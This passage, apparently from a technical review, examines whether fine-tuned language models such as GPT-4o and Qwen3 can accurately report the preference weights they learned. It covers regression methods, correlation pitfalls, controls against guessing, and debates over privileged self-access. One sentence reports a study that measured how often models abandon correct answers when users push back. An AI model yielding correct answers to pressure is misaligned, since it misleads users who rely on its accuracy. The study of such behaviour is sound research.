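For each choice $t$, $P_t$ is the probability of A according to the formula, and $y_t$ is 1 if the model chose A and 0 if it chose B. The first sum is higher when the coefficients make the model's actual choices probable. The second penalizes large coefficients.

The penalty is equally strong in the two studies. Plunkett and colleagues give each coefficient a standard normal prior, an initial assumption that the coefficient probably lies within one or two units of zero. The logarithm of that prior is $-\beta_i^2/2$ plus a constant. (Their software explores the plausible coefficients around the maximum instead of stopping at it.) Atkinson and colleagues use an L2 penalty, and their setting for it produces the same $-\beta_i^2/2$ term.

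| | Plunkett and colleagues | Atkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New choices per character | 50 | 16 |
| Data from each choice | The letter A or B | The model's probability of answering A |
| Scale of the learned weights | As fitted | Rescaled so that the largest is 100 or −100 |
| Correlation | Pooled over all 500 attributes | Calculated for each character, then averaged |

Plunkett and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, so the model always gives its most probable letter. A model that gives A a probability of 52% then looks the same as one that gives it 98%. Atkinson and colleagues preserve this difference by using the probability itself as $y_t$, which is called soft labelling. Their software accepts only definite labels, so they enter each pair twice, once as a choice of A and once as a choice of B, and weight the two entries by the model's probabilities.

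Researchers can estimate five weights from only sixteen choices by using the model's probabilities. Each probability gives an equation, while the chosen letter alone would give only an inequality. If the model followed the logistic formula exactly, five probabilities would normally be enough to solve for all five coefficients.

Atkinson and colleagues also leave out the intercept, a constant that would account for any tendency to answer A regardless of the options. If a Qwen3 model has such a tendency, that tendency adds error to the estimated weights.

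The learned weights came close to the targets. Decision performance was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. All five sizes of Qwen3 eventually reached about 0.9, and the tuned 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.92. As a rough guide, two sets of weights with a correlation of 0.84 lead to different choices in about 18% of random pairs, mostly pairs where the options are nearly tied. Some of the shortfall must come from the estimation, because 50 letters cannot determine five weights exactly, so GPT-4o had probably learned its preferences somewhat better than 0.84 suggests.

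### Why choices cannot reveal the scale

Suppose one character has weights of 10 and −5 on two attributes, and another has weights of 100 and −50 on the same two. Only the ratios between weights affect the choices, so both characters produce identical training data. Neither the model nor the researchers can infer from error-free choices which character cares more.

*Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* (Kuchelmeister and van de Geer, 2024) splits a set of coefficients into its direction, which fixes the ratios between them, and its overall length. The direction alone determines which option the formula favours. The length of the fitted coefficients estimates how strong the preferences are relative to the noise in the choices, so it would stay the same if both doubled.

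For the two hotels Prometheus compared earlier, the weighted totals differed by 40.9 in favour of B. If the coefficients are his target weights divided by 40, the formula gives B a probability of 74%. If they are the target weights divided by 10, the probability is 98%. At temperature 0, the model answers B either way.

This matters when researchers pool the weights of several characters into one correlation. Suppose a model has learned both of the characters above perfectly, and the regression returns 4 and −2 for each. The correlation between these four coefficients and the targets of 10, −5, 100 and −50 is only 0.76. Rescaling each character's largest weight to 100, in both the targets and the estimates, turns every pair into 100 and −50 and raises the correlation to 1.

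The effect is much smaller for five weights drawn at random, because few characters have only small weights. If a model learned every ratio perfectly and the fitted coefficients had the same overall length for every character, the pooled correlation with Plunkett and colleagues' unscaled targets would be about 0.98. So scale can explain only a little of the gap between 0.84 and 1.

Reports can also have this problem. A model might report one character's weights on a scale that reaches 100 and another's on a scale that reaches only 50, with all the ratios right in both cases. That would lower a correlation pooled across characters but leave each character's own correlation at 1. Atkinson and colleagues compute each correlation within a single character, so rescaling doesn't affect it.

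### When choices are too consistent

Logistic regression works poorly when a model follows its preferences perfectly. Statisticians call data separable if some set of coefficients predicts every choice correctly. If a model always picks the option with the higher weighted total, the data are separable no matter how many choices researchers collect.

Without the penalty, no finite set of coefficients would then be the best, because if every choice is on the correct side, scaling up the coefficients always improves the fit. In the hotel example, making the coefficients four times as large raised the probability of the observed choice from 74% to 98%, and making them larger still would bring it closer to 100%. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* cites Albert and Anderson's finding that finite estimates exist only when the data are not separable. Strong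 effects and small samples make separation more likely, and both are present when a well-trained model answers 50 questions.

In practice, software stops searching at an arbitrary point. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* warns that different programs can give considerably different estimates for the same separable data. Some analysts respond by removing variables until the problem disappears. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, point out that this usually removes the strongest predictors. For Prometheus, it could discard guest rating, the attribute he cares about most.

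A penalty equal to half the squared length of the coefficients prevents this. When all the coefficients are zero, each choice has a probability of one half, so other coefficients can raise the first sum by at most $\log 2$ per choice, or about 34.7 for 50 choices. The penalty exceeds that gain when the length is above 8.3, so the fitted coefficients can't be longer than that. With 16 choices the limit is 4.7. Raw coefficients from the two studies could therefore differ in size just because the researchers asked different numbers of questions.

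Soft labels also help keep the coefficients from growing without limit. If a model gives A a probability of 98%, the label gives B the other 2%, and coefficients that kept growing would fit that 2% badly.

A penalty affects attributes evenly only if they are on a common scale. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a voter's age, which should not have the same prior when measured in months as in years. For hotels, dividing each difference by the attribute's range solves this problem. Without this step, the penalty would shrink a coefficient per star heavily and a coefficient per square foot hardly at all.

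The penalty is still fairly strong. For differences between options drawn uniformly from their ranges, the prior Gelman and colleagues recommend would be about three times as wide as the standard normal and would allow occasional very large coefficients. The standard normal's stronger pull towards zero mostly shrinks the coefficients' overall size, which doesn't affect correlations, but it can also shift their ratios slightly.

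### What noise does to a correlation

Even without sampling noise, the learned weights depend on which pairs of options the researchers happened to draw. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects real differences and not error of this kind. If the errors are random, they pull the observed correlation towards zero:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_L\,\rho_R}$$

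Here $\rho_L$ is the reliability of the learned weights and $\rho_R$ is that of the reported weights. Suppose a model's true faithfulness is 0.6. If the learned weights had a reliability of 0.8 and the reports were perfectly reliable, researchers would observe a faithfulness of $0.6\times\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.54. If the reports also had a reliability of 0.8, researchers would observe 0.48. Both studies reduce noise in the reports by averaging over several prompts, 10 for each character in the 2025 study and 24 in the later one.

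One way to measure reliability is to split the choices in half, estimate the weights from each half and see how well the two sets agree. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 language models that judged which of two responses to a query was better. The reliability of the fitted weights ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, high enough that a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as at least 0.57. But the study drew on a collection of 50,013 response pairs, and a fit to 50 or 16 choices could easily be less reliable.

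Researchers can use the target weights to set a lower limit on the learned weights' reliability without splitting the data. They have no such limit when they study a model's native weights. Because the targets are known exactly, the correlation between learned and target weights can't exceed the square root of the learned weights' reliability. GPT-4o's decision performance of 0.84 therefore implies a reliability of at least 0.84², or 0.71, and GPT-4o-mini's implies at least 0.76. Errors in GPT-4o's learned weights could make a true faithfulness of 0.6 look like 0.50, but no lower.

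### Pooled and per-character correlations

Plunkett and colleagues calculate one correlation across all 500 attributes, while Atkinson and colleagues calculate a correlation over five attributes for each character and average the results. The two methods can give very different values for the same reports.

Suppose one character's weights all lie between 60 and 100, another's all lie between −100 and −60, and a model reports the right signs but scrambles the order of the weights within each character. The pooled correlation would be above 0.9 because the signs separate the two characters, but the average of the two characters' own correlations could be zero. Differences in scale between characters lower the pooled correlation but not the average.

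Morris and colleagues scored the same human data in two ways. Across three studies, a single regression over all participants and attributes gave standardised coefficients of 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52 between reported and fitted weights. Correlations calculated separately for each participant averaged 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57. Many participants had relied on one attribute and got a correlation close to 1 by naming it. Excluding them widened the gap in the first study, to 0.44 and 0.75, so they do not explain it.

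A correlation over five attributes is also noisy. If a model guessed at random, its correlations for individual characters would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and roughly one character in twenty would score above 0.8 by luck. Averaging over 100 characters reduces the standard deviation to 0.05. Atkinson and colleagues used only 32 characters when they compared model sizes, so the standard deviation of those averages would be about 0.09.

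We therefore can't conclude that Qwen3, at 0.92, learned its preferences better than GPT-4o did at 0.84. Comparisons within either study are safer, because the researchers in each study calculated all their figures the same way.

### If the model does not use a weighted sum

Logistic regression produces five coefficients however the model makes its choices. A model could choose by noise level alone, as some people choose by a single attribute, and the regression output would look just as orderly.

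Researchers usually fit the coefficients to some choices and test how well they predict others. Freedman and Toni's regression, which used a weighted sum of the attributes, predicted 80.4% of new choices, while a rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2%. They then tried two more flexible formulas. One let the step from low to medium count for more or less than half the step from low to high, and the other estimated a separate probability for each combination of attribute differences. These predicted 80.5% and 80.6%, barely better than the weighted sum. Much of the remaining error probably came from the model's inconsistent answers. When the researchers repeated a problem, reordered its attributes or swapped the labels, two answers agreed only 73% of the time.

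The researchers also tested the fitted weights by removing attributes from the prompt. In 314 cases, the attribute a model named as most important differed from the one the regression identified. Removing the regression's attribute changed the model's choice in 59% of these cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was therefore more accurate than the model's own report about what the choice depended on, though far from perfect.

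Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate weights. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who chose between candidates with five features. These people used a weighted sum when the choice was clear, but when they were torn or indifferent, some went by the most important feature that favoured either candidate. A learner that assumed a weighted sum throughout gave the top feature too much weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average when all the weights added up to 1. Yet decisions based on these weights lost only 1.1% of the value at stake on average.

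Morris and colleagues argue that a poorly fitting formula adds noise and so makes people look less accurate than they are, which holds if the misfit is random. But if the regression and the model's reports both exaggerate the top attribute's weight, the shared error could make the model look more accurate than it is.

Researchers who train the preferences into a model can make a further check because they know that a weighted sum produced the labels. Atkinson and colleagues required a decision performance of at least 0.9 from the models they trained on single characters, partly to ensure that each model's decision process was close to linear. This threshold would exclude a model that based its decisions only on noise when the character had several strong preferences, but it would not exclude every alternative to the weighted sum.

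A model could ignore the size of each difference and give an attribute's whole weight to whichever hotel has more of it. Fitted to enough of this model's choices, Prometheus's coefficients would still have a correlation above 0.9 with his target weights, but the model would get some close choices wrong. When hotel B has 4.9 stars and is 3.9 miles from the centre, for example, the weighted sum favours A by 1.1 points, while this model would favour B by 68. Researchers could detect the shortcut by comparing how well the two rules predict such choices. If they looked only at the correlation, they might judge the model's report of how much each attribute counts to be accurate, even though it leaves out that the size of the difference doesn't matter.

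## Do random weights rule out guessing from background knowledge?

Plunkett and colleagues drew the target weights at random so that knowing what most people want from a condo wouldn't help the model guess them. This works if the model's reports are compared with the target weights, but both studies compare them with its learned weights, which may retain some of its original preferences, so the researchers need a further control.

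### The argument from independence

The case for random weights rests on two premises:

1. A random number generator produced the target weights, so they are independent of everything the model read in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a vast collection of text. They are also independent of the report prompt, which contains only a character, a product and two randomly generated options.
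2. A guess from background knowledge can draw only on pretraining and the prompt.

A guess from background knowledge can therefore match the target weights only by chance. If a model's reports match them much better than chance, the information must have come from preference training, though it may have reached the reports without passing through the process that makes the choices (causal bypassing).

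Guesses from background knowledge have an average correlation of zero with 500 independent random weights. The standard error is $1/\sqrt{499}$, or about 0.045, so roughly 95% of such correlations fall between −0.09 and 0.09. Knowing more about real shoppers doesn't widen this range. The argument is strong only when researchers test many characters, because a correlation over five attributes is very noisy.

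The first premise also depends on timing. The version of GPT-4o in the 2025 study dates from August 2024, before the researchers published their data. A model trained on later text might have learned the weights from the published data, but researchers can restore the independence by drawing new ones.

Suppose the program had instead drawn sensible weights, between 20 and 100 for attributes most people want and between −100 and −20 for attributes most people avoid, with equal numbers of each. A model could then report +60 for everything desirable and −60 for everything undesirable. Its reports would correlate with the targets at about 0.93, even though it had learned nothing about any character.

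Native weights pose a similar problem. Plunkett and colleagues had the preference-trained models make choices and report attribute weights for 100 new characters whose preferences they had not been trained on, such as Jean Valjean shopping for cereal. The reports correlated with the native weights at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, not much below the 0.54 and 0.50 for trained preferences. But common sense about cereal could produce both the choices and the reports for Jean Valjean, so the scores for new characters are much weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

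### How much could leftover preferences explain?

In the earlier example, the model learned a weight of −40 on floor area for Macbeth instead of the target of −70, a leftover of +30. If a model ignored its training and reported that Macbeth likes large condos, it would be wrong about the target, but its report would agree with the leftover. Over many attributes, agreement of this kind would raise the model's faithfulness.

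Plunkett and colleagues note that models which "retain some of their original common-sense-influenced weights" might be able to guess some of what they learned. They don't calculate how much models could guess this way, but their published correlations set an upper limit.

To find it, put the target weights $T$ and the learned weights $L$ on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between them (the decision performance). The learned weights then split into two parts:

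$$L = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

Here $E$ is the part of the learned weights that is uncorrelated with the targets. A report identical to $E$ would have zero correlation with the targets and a correlation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ with the learned weights.

No report unrelated to the targets can do better. *When is correlation transitive?* gives a proof of the general rule. If $X$ and $Y$ have a correlation of $a$, and $Y$ and $Z$ have a correlation of $b$, then the correlation $c$ between $X$ and $Z$ must satisfy

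$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\; c\;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Let $X$ be the reports, $Y$ the targets and $Z$ the learned weights. For a pure guess, $a$ is zero and $b$ is the decision performance $r$, so faithfulness can be at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For GPT-4o, $r$ was 0.84, which gives a limit of 0.54, and measured faithfulness was 0.54. For GPT-4o-mini, $r$ was 0.87, which gives a limit of 0.49, and measured faithfulness was 0.50. Judging by these correlations alone, leftover preferences could explain almost all of the measured faithfulness.

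This limit is a worst case. To reach it, a guess would have to reproduce every deviation of the learned weights from the targets, including regression errors that nobody could guess. Suppose the learned weights had a reliability of 0.8, so that a fifth of their variation was estimation error. For GPT-4o, 29.4% of the variation is unrelated to the targets (1 − 0.84²), which would leave 9.4% for real deviations. A perfect guess of those deviations would reach a correlation of $\sqrt{0.094}$, or about 0.31. For GPT-4o-mini, it would reach about 0.21.

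The limit also falls as decision performance rises. By checkpoint 3000, the tuned 32-billion-parameter model that Atkinson and colleagues trained had a decision performance of 0.92, so a pure guess could reach at most 0.39. Its faithfulness was 0.83, far more than leftover preferences could explain. At checkpoint 1000, the limit was 0.57 and faithfulness was only about 0.25, so any accuracy in the reports at that stage could have come from common sense.

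### Asking the original models

Plunkett and colleagues also measured directly how accurate guessing would be. They gave the report prompts to the original GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which had the same background knowledge but had not been trained on the characters' choices. They then compared the answers with the weights that the preference-trained versions had learned.

The correlation was 0.10 for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19) and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini (95% interval −0.09 to 0.08). The small positive correlation for GPT-4o suggests that a little of its common sense survived preference training. But the original model's guesses account for only about 1% of the variation in the learned weights (0.10²), while the trained model's reports account for about 29% (0.54²).

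The comparison is fair only if the original model guesses as well as the trained model would. It might guess worse if it misreads the question. For instance, it might treat the scale from −100 to 100 as a measure of importance and give every attribute a positive number. It would then report +80 for noise while choosing quiet hotels, and researchers would underestimate how accurate guessing can be. The scores of 0.46 and 0.40 for new characters don't rule this out, because they come from models that had already had preference training.

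### Comparing reports with the targets

Researchers can avoid that assumption by correlating the reports with the target weights. A model can't match the targets by guessing from background knowledge, however it reads the prompt. If the correlation is well outside the range expected by chance, preference training must have supplied some of the information in the reports.

Plunkett and colleagues don't report this correlation, but it can be calculated from their public data. The figures they do report barely constrain it. For GPT-4o, the inequality above allows any value from about 0 to 0.91. If reports and targets were related only through the learned weights, the correlation would be the product of the other two, 0.54 × 0.84, or about 0.45, which would be ten standard errors above zero.

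The evidence from the later Qwen3 checkpoint is stronger. Its decision performance of 0.92 and faithfulness of 0.83 imply that its reports have an average correlation with the targets of more than 0.5, while a chance result averaged over 100 characters has a standard error of only 0.05. Atkinson and colleagues also calculated the correlation directly in a separate test that let the model reason in writing before it answered, and they describe it as high by the end of training.

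This comparison is a good way to find out where the information in a report came from, but faithfulness is a better measure of the report's accuracy.

### Why choices and reports need separate context windows

Random weights don't prevent a model from inferring its preferences from its own choices. The choices depend on the weights, so a model that could reread its choices could estimate the weights from them, much as the researchers do with a regression.

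A model would need to see very few of its own choices to estimate its weights from them. Suppose each report prompt also showed which of the two options the model had picked. For each attribute, the model could then report how far the chosen option exceeded the rejected one, as a share of the attribute's range. If it had picked the noisier hotel, for example, it would report that it likes noise. With weights and options drawn as in the 2025 study, a rough calculation gives this rule a correlation of about 0.35 with the weights after one choice per character. If the reports were averaged over ten prompts, each showing a different choice, the correlation would be about 0.75, well above the 0.54 that GPT-4o achieved.

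Both studies prevent this by using a fresh context window for every choice and report, and by telling the model not to state its decision in a report.

A model might still silently choose between the hotels as it reads the report prompt, then infer its weights from that choice. The choice would depend on what the model had learned, so this wouldn't be guessing from background knowledge. But the model would be working out its preferences from its behaviour, as an outsider does. Reports that change with the pair of hotels in the prompt would be one sign of this.

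Researchers can't give people a fresh context window. In the human experiments by Morris and colleagues, participants made 100 choices and then reported their weights, so they could have relied on their memory of those choices. To test for this, the researchers recruited a second group as observers, showed each observer all the choices one participant had made, and paid them to estimate that participant's weights accurately.

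The original participants were more accurate about themselves than the observers were about them. This suggests that some of the participants' accuracy came from awareness of how they had chosen. Morris and colleagues compare the difference between awareness and inference to the difference between hearing a song in your head and inferring it from your humming.

### Privileged compared with whom?

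Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that isn't available to others. Plunkett and colleagues rule out general knowledge and inference from past choices, and conclude that the models must be using "some kind of privileged self-knowledge".

Singh and colleagues largely accept this. They consider the 2025 study the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, and agree that its design controls well for privileged access. But they add in a footnote that an outsider who can sample enough of the model's choices can estimate the weights too, which is how the researchers measure them. The model's access is therefore privileged only compared with an observer who sees a single context window.

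*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that also depends on what the observer may see. It says that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if, first, someone who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover the quantity and, second, the model can, because its internal states encode it. The trained weights meet the first condition if the texts are one report prompt and the reply without the reported weights, but not if the texts include fifty choices by the same character.

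Aoki and colleagues designed their own experiment so that the visible text would reveal nothing. They told models to repeat one fixed sentence and try to raise a score, without explaining that the score depended on their internal activity. Across four models and three datasets, the models showed only small and inconsistent signs of control. This tested whether models can change their internal states, which may be harder than reporting them.

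Singh and colleagues base their objection on a stricter criterion. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any available to a third party who has no special knowledge of the situation and uses no more computation. The process may still make mistakes.

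Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, which counts an accurate self-description as introspection if the state it describes helped to cause it. They object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, and the state of their body did cause the reading, but anyone else in the room could read the thermometer just as well.

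Their experiments concern a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. Other models shown the same prompts and sentences were no less accurate than the model that had written the sentences, and neither did better than chance.

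For attribute weights, the relevant third party is someone who can also prompt the model, as Song and colleagues allow. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character. An outsider could use ten prompts to ask for choices instead. Each reply would be a single letter rather than five named numbers, so this would take no more computation. If the choices followed the learned weights exactly, the simple rule from the previous section would give the outsider a correlation of about 0.75. Inconsistent choices and errors in the learned weights would lower that figure, but it would have to fall a lot to reach GPT-4o's 0.54.

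By this criterion, GPT-4o probably lacks privileged access to its trained weights, even though its reports contain information it could not have guessed. This conclusion rests on an estimate, and a real comparison with an outsider would be more convincing. Such comparisons are rare. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) finds only one genuine independent observer of a model's visible output in the work it reviews, in the temperature study. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

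Morris and colleagues' use of observers would be easy to adapt to language models. Researchers could show a second model ten of GPT-4o's choices for each character, ask it to estimate the weights, and compare its accuracy with that of GPT-4o's own ten reports.

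## How accurately do models report the weights they learned?

The preference training data included no examples of reports, but after training, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could both describe their learned weights moderately well. Plunkett and colleagues found that reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini across all 500 attributes.

As a rough guide, reports with a correlation of 0.54 give the right sign for about two in three attribute weights. All five signs are right for about one character in seven, compared with one in 32 for random guessing. Someone using GPT-4o's reports to predict its choice between two random condos would be right about 68% of the time.

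The researchers then tried to improve the reports through introspection training, and tested whether the improvement extended to preferences they had not trained into the models. The table gives the faithfulness they measured, with a 95% interval wherever they report one for a single correlation.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before introspection training | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |
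| Trained preferences, after introspection training | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.80) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) |
| Native preferences, before introspection training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after introspection training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The intervals come from a statistical model that treats every attribute as a separate observation. Each character has five attributes, and their errors may be related, so the intervals may be somewhat too narrow. They also leave out differences between training runs. Other training settings might have changed faithfulness by far more than the intervals indicate, as they did in later experiments on other models.

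### Fifty examples of correct reports

For introspection training, the researchers wrote one example for each of the first 50 characters, pairing the report prompt with the correct weights. They fine-tuned each preference-trained model on these 50 examples and tested it on the other 50 characters. Then they repeated the experiment with the two halves swapped and averaged the results. Each model's training data therefore included the choices of every character it was tested on, but no report of that character's weights.

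This took 150 updates, a tenth as many as preference training, but faithfulness rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The 95% interval for the overall improvement is 0.16 to 0.29. Reports this accurate would predict about 77% of a model's choices between random pairs.

The examples used the target weights as the "correct" weights so that the models would not simply learn to report the gaps between target and learned weights. Plunkett and colleagues think these gaps plausibly reflect common-sense biases. If the examples had contained the learned weights, the model could have picked up the shortcut of shifting every reported weight a little towards what people normally want. That would have made its reports on the other 50 characters more faithful without the model drawing any more on what it had learned about them. Because the target weights are random, examples that contain them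 don't reward this shortcut.

The drawback is that the examples taught the model to give slightly inaccurate answers. If a model reported every target weight exactly, its faithfulness would equal its decision performance, which was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models' faithfulness came fairly close to these values.

The higher scores are also stronger evidence that the models weren't just guessing. They are well above 0.54 and 0.49, the highest scores the two models could have reached with guesses unrelated to their target weights. If the models' decision performance stayed the same, the inequality for three correlations implies that the new reports correlated with the target weights at 0.26 or more for GPT-4o and 0.33 or more for GPT-4o-mini. Even 0.26 is more than five standard errors above zero, so the reports must contain some information from preference training.

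It is less clear what the 50 examples taught the model. They may have given it better access to its weights, but they also show how to use the scale, because about half of their numbers are negative. Suppose the model had been reporting how important noise was to a character, whether or not the character liked it. It could learn from the examples to add a minus sign when the character disliked noise. Its faithfulness would rise, even though its access to the weights hadn't improved. Scoring the signs and sizes of the reported weights separately, before and after training, would show how much of the gain came from learning to use the scale.

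Singh and colleagues raise the broader concern that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one specific task rather than reveal a general capacity. On this view, the experiment shows what kind of self-report models can be trained to give. The objection applies less to the scores of 0.54 and 0.50, because the training before them included no reports.

### Preferences nobody trained in

People who want to understand a model's decisions will mostly ask about preferences that no experimenter trained into it. For their third experiment, Plunkett and colleagues therefore used 100 new characters, each shopping for a new kind of product. They had the preference-trained models make 100 choices for each character and estimated the native weights from these choices. They collected the models' reports before and after introspection training, which this time used examples from all 100 original characters.

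Faithfulness rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.35 for the overall effect. These gains are slightly larger than those for trained preferences, but the models also had twice as many examples to learn from. In a later summary, Plunkett and colleagues conclude that the models "were learning some more general ability or tendency" to report accurately how they make tradeoffs. Singh and colleagues also take the result as a sign that the training generalises.

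However, the native weights are not random, unlike the weights in the other two experiments, so common sense could shape both the choices and the reports.

Introspection training could improve such reports too. Suppose a model chooses cheap cereal for Jean Valjean because it associates him with poverty, and at first gives price a weight of +80 to show that it matters a lot to him. A hundred examples with negative numbers could teach it to write −80 instead. Faithfulness would go up because the model had become better at expressing common sense as signed weights. The original models' poor guesses don't rule this out, because the researchers compared those guesses with trained preferences, which common sense could not predict.

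To test for self-knowledge, a suitable control would ask a model the same question about somebody else. *Strangers to Themselves* makes this kind of comparison for twelve model configurations and nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each school or university subject. Models saw the exact test questions, and their predictions of their own rates had an average correlation of 0.24 with the actual rates. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation, 0.35. Without these comparisons, the 0.24 might have been mistaken for modest self-knowledge.

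For the cereals, researchers could ask an original model, or a model from another developer, which weights Jean Valjean would use. If its answers matched GPT-4o's native weights about as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, the 0.71 would be no evidence of self-knowledge. But that result would be hard to interpret if all models chose cereal in the same way, because GPT-4o would then have almost nothing distinctive to report. *Strangers to Themselves* found that about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model in a test of which subjects models found difficult, compared with about 97% in some tests of whether models followed policies while acting as agents.

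Fine-tuning can also change the behaviour a model is supposed to describe. In the same study, models trained on records of their own behaviour began to behave differently, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues report fitting regressions to choices made both before and after introspection training, which should guard against this problem.

The second experiment therefore provides better evidence that the training generalises, even though it tested a smaller generalisation. The weights of the 50 test characters were random and independent of the weights in the examples, so a model could not have inferred Macbeth's taste in condos from Thor's taste in refrigerators. Training on reports about some characters improved reports about others. It is plausible but unproven that the training also improves access to native preferences. Plunkett and colleagues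 tested only choices between options with several attributes, and they write that the training "likely doesn't yet generalize very far".

### Choosing well and reporting badly

Atkinson and colleagues studied how reports change during preference training, without any introspection training. Their five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all quickly learned to choose well, even the small ones.

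Before any preference training, larger models' reports matched their choices more closely than smaller models' reports did, probably because common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. Preference training then changed the choices, and the reports matched them less closely, as we would expect if a model started choosing noisy washing machines for Gregor Samsa but kept reporting that he likes quiet ones.

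In the experiment that compared model sizes, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover, returning towards the moderate faithfulness it had started with. By then, common sense probably no longer explained the agreement between its reports and its choices, because the choices followed random weights.

The 32-billion-parameter model with tuned training settings did much better. Over 100 characters, its scores changed as follows.

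| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000, the model's choices between random pairs already followed the target weights fairly closely, but its reports would predict only about 58% of those choices. By checkpoint 3000, they would predict about 81%. The reports therefore improved mostly after the model had learned most of what it would learn about choosing.

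Atkinson and colleagues compare this to grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to solve new problems of the same kind. The resemblance is limited, because the Qwen3 model could already make good choices between new pairs of options at checkpoint 1000, and the late improvement was in a different task that it had not been trained on.

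If the researchers had stopped at checkpoint 1000, they might have concluded that a model of this size can't describe preferences it has learned from examples. A low score at one point in training is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Longer preference training might also have raised GPT-4o's score above 0.54. The Qwen3 model reached 0.83 without training on any example reports, while GPT-4o reached 0.74 after training on 50. But the two studies calculate their correlations differently, and Atkinson and colleagues chose the Qwen3 settings partly for faithfulness, so the comparison doesn't show that longer preference training works better than introspection training.

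Model size may also matter less than the five Qwen3 runs suggest. The 14-billion-parameter model reported much more faithfully when the researchers trained only its early layers, so it was evidently large enough to report fairly accurately.

### Reports that point the wrong way

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had faithfulness scores noticeably below zero. Attributes they reported weighting positively tended to count negatively in their choices. A model that had learned nothing it could report should score close to zero, because its guesses would be right about as often as wrong. A strongly negative score means that the reports do carry information about the choices, and that reversing every sign would give a better description of them.

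Chance could be part of the explanation. Atkinson and colleagues scored all five model sizes on the same 32 characters. If those characters' random weights happened to go slightly against common sense, any model that kept giving common-sense answers would score below zero. With 32 characters, this could easily produce a score of −0.1 and occasionally one near −0.2, but not a much lower one.

The researchers speculate that small models store the preferences only in later layers, in a form that leads to unfaithful reports. They list the negative scores among their open questions. Even if small models do store the preferences only in later layers, that doesn't yet explain why their reports would be reversed rather than uninformative.

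### Written reasoning and a second model family

In nearly all of these tests, the Qwen3 models had to answer without reasoning in writing first. Atkinson and colleagues switched reasoning on only for 19 checkpoints from a single run of the 32-billion-parameter model, and the training in that run had not used reasoning. By the end of the run, decision performance and faithfulness were both high and close to their values without reasoning. Faithfulness also stayed comparatively high throughout the run, without the pronounced early collapse that occurred when reasoning was off.

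Reasoning may have helped the model retrieve preferences that it could not yet report directly. Alternatively, when a half-trained model works out in writing which hotel Prometheus would prefer, it may use the usual reasons for wanting a quiet hotel with good ratings, and use them again when it reports his weights. His choices and the reports would then agree for the same reason they did before training.

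Written reasoning also makes it harder to separate reports from choices. The report prompt tells the model not to state its decision, but a model that reasons first can compare the two hotels, choose one and infer the weights from that comparison, all in the same context. The high correlation between reports and target weights late in training shows that the reports reflected what the model had learned, but not whether the model inferred the weights this way. The result also comes from a single run, with no estimate of its uncertainty.

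Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models from Google's openly available Gemma-4 family, the small E4B and one with 31 billion parameters. They tried 15 combinations of model and training settings. Some runs with the larger model scored at least 0.9 on decision performance and at least 0.8 on faithfulness. In every other run with strong decision performance, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower.

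As with Qwen3, only the larger model gave accurate reports, and it did so only in some runs. One 31-billion-parameter run had high faithfulness, while another had low faithfulness. The training settings made a large difference to how accurately models reported their weights, even when the models chose about equally well. We therefore can't infer from the narrow intervals around GPT-4o's scores how another training run would have turned out.

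The delay did not reappear in the Gemma-4 runs, where faithfulness either rose together with decision performance or stayed low. The long gap between learning to choose and learning to report may therefore be specific to Qwen3 or to its training. In both families, though, a model can learn to choose well without becoming able to report how it chooses.

### How accurate are people?

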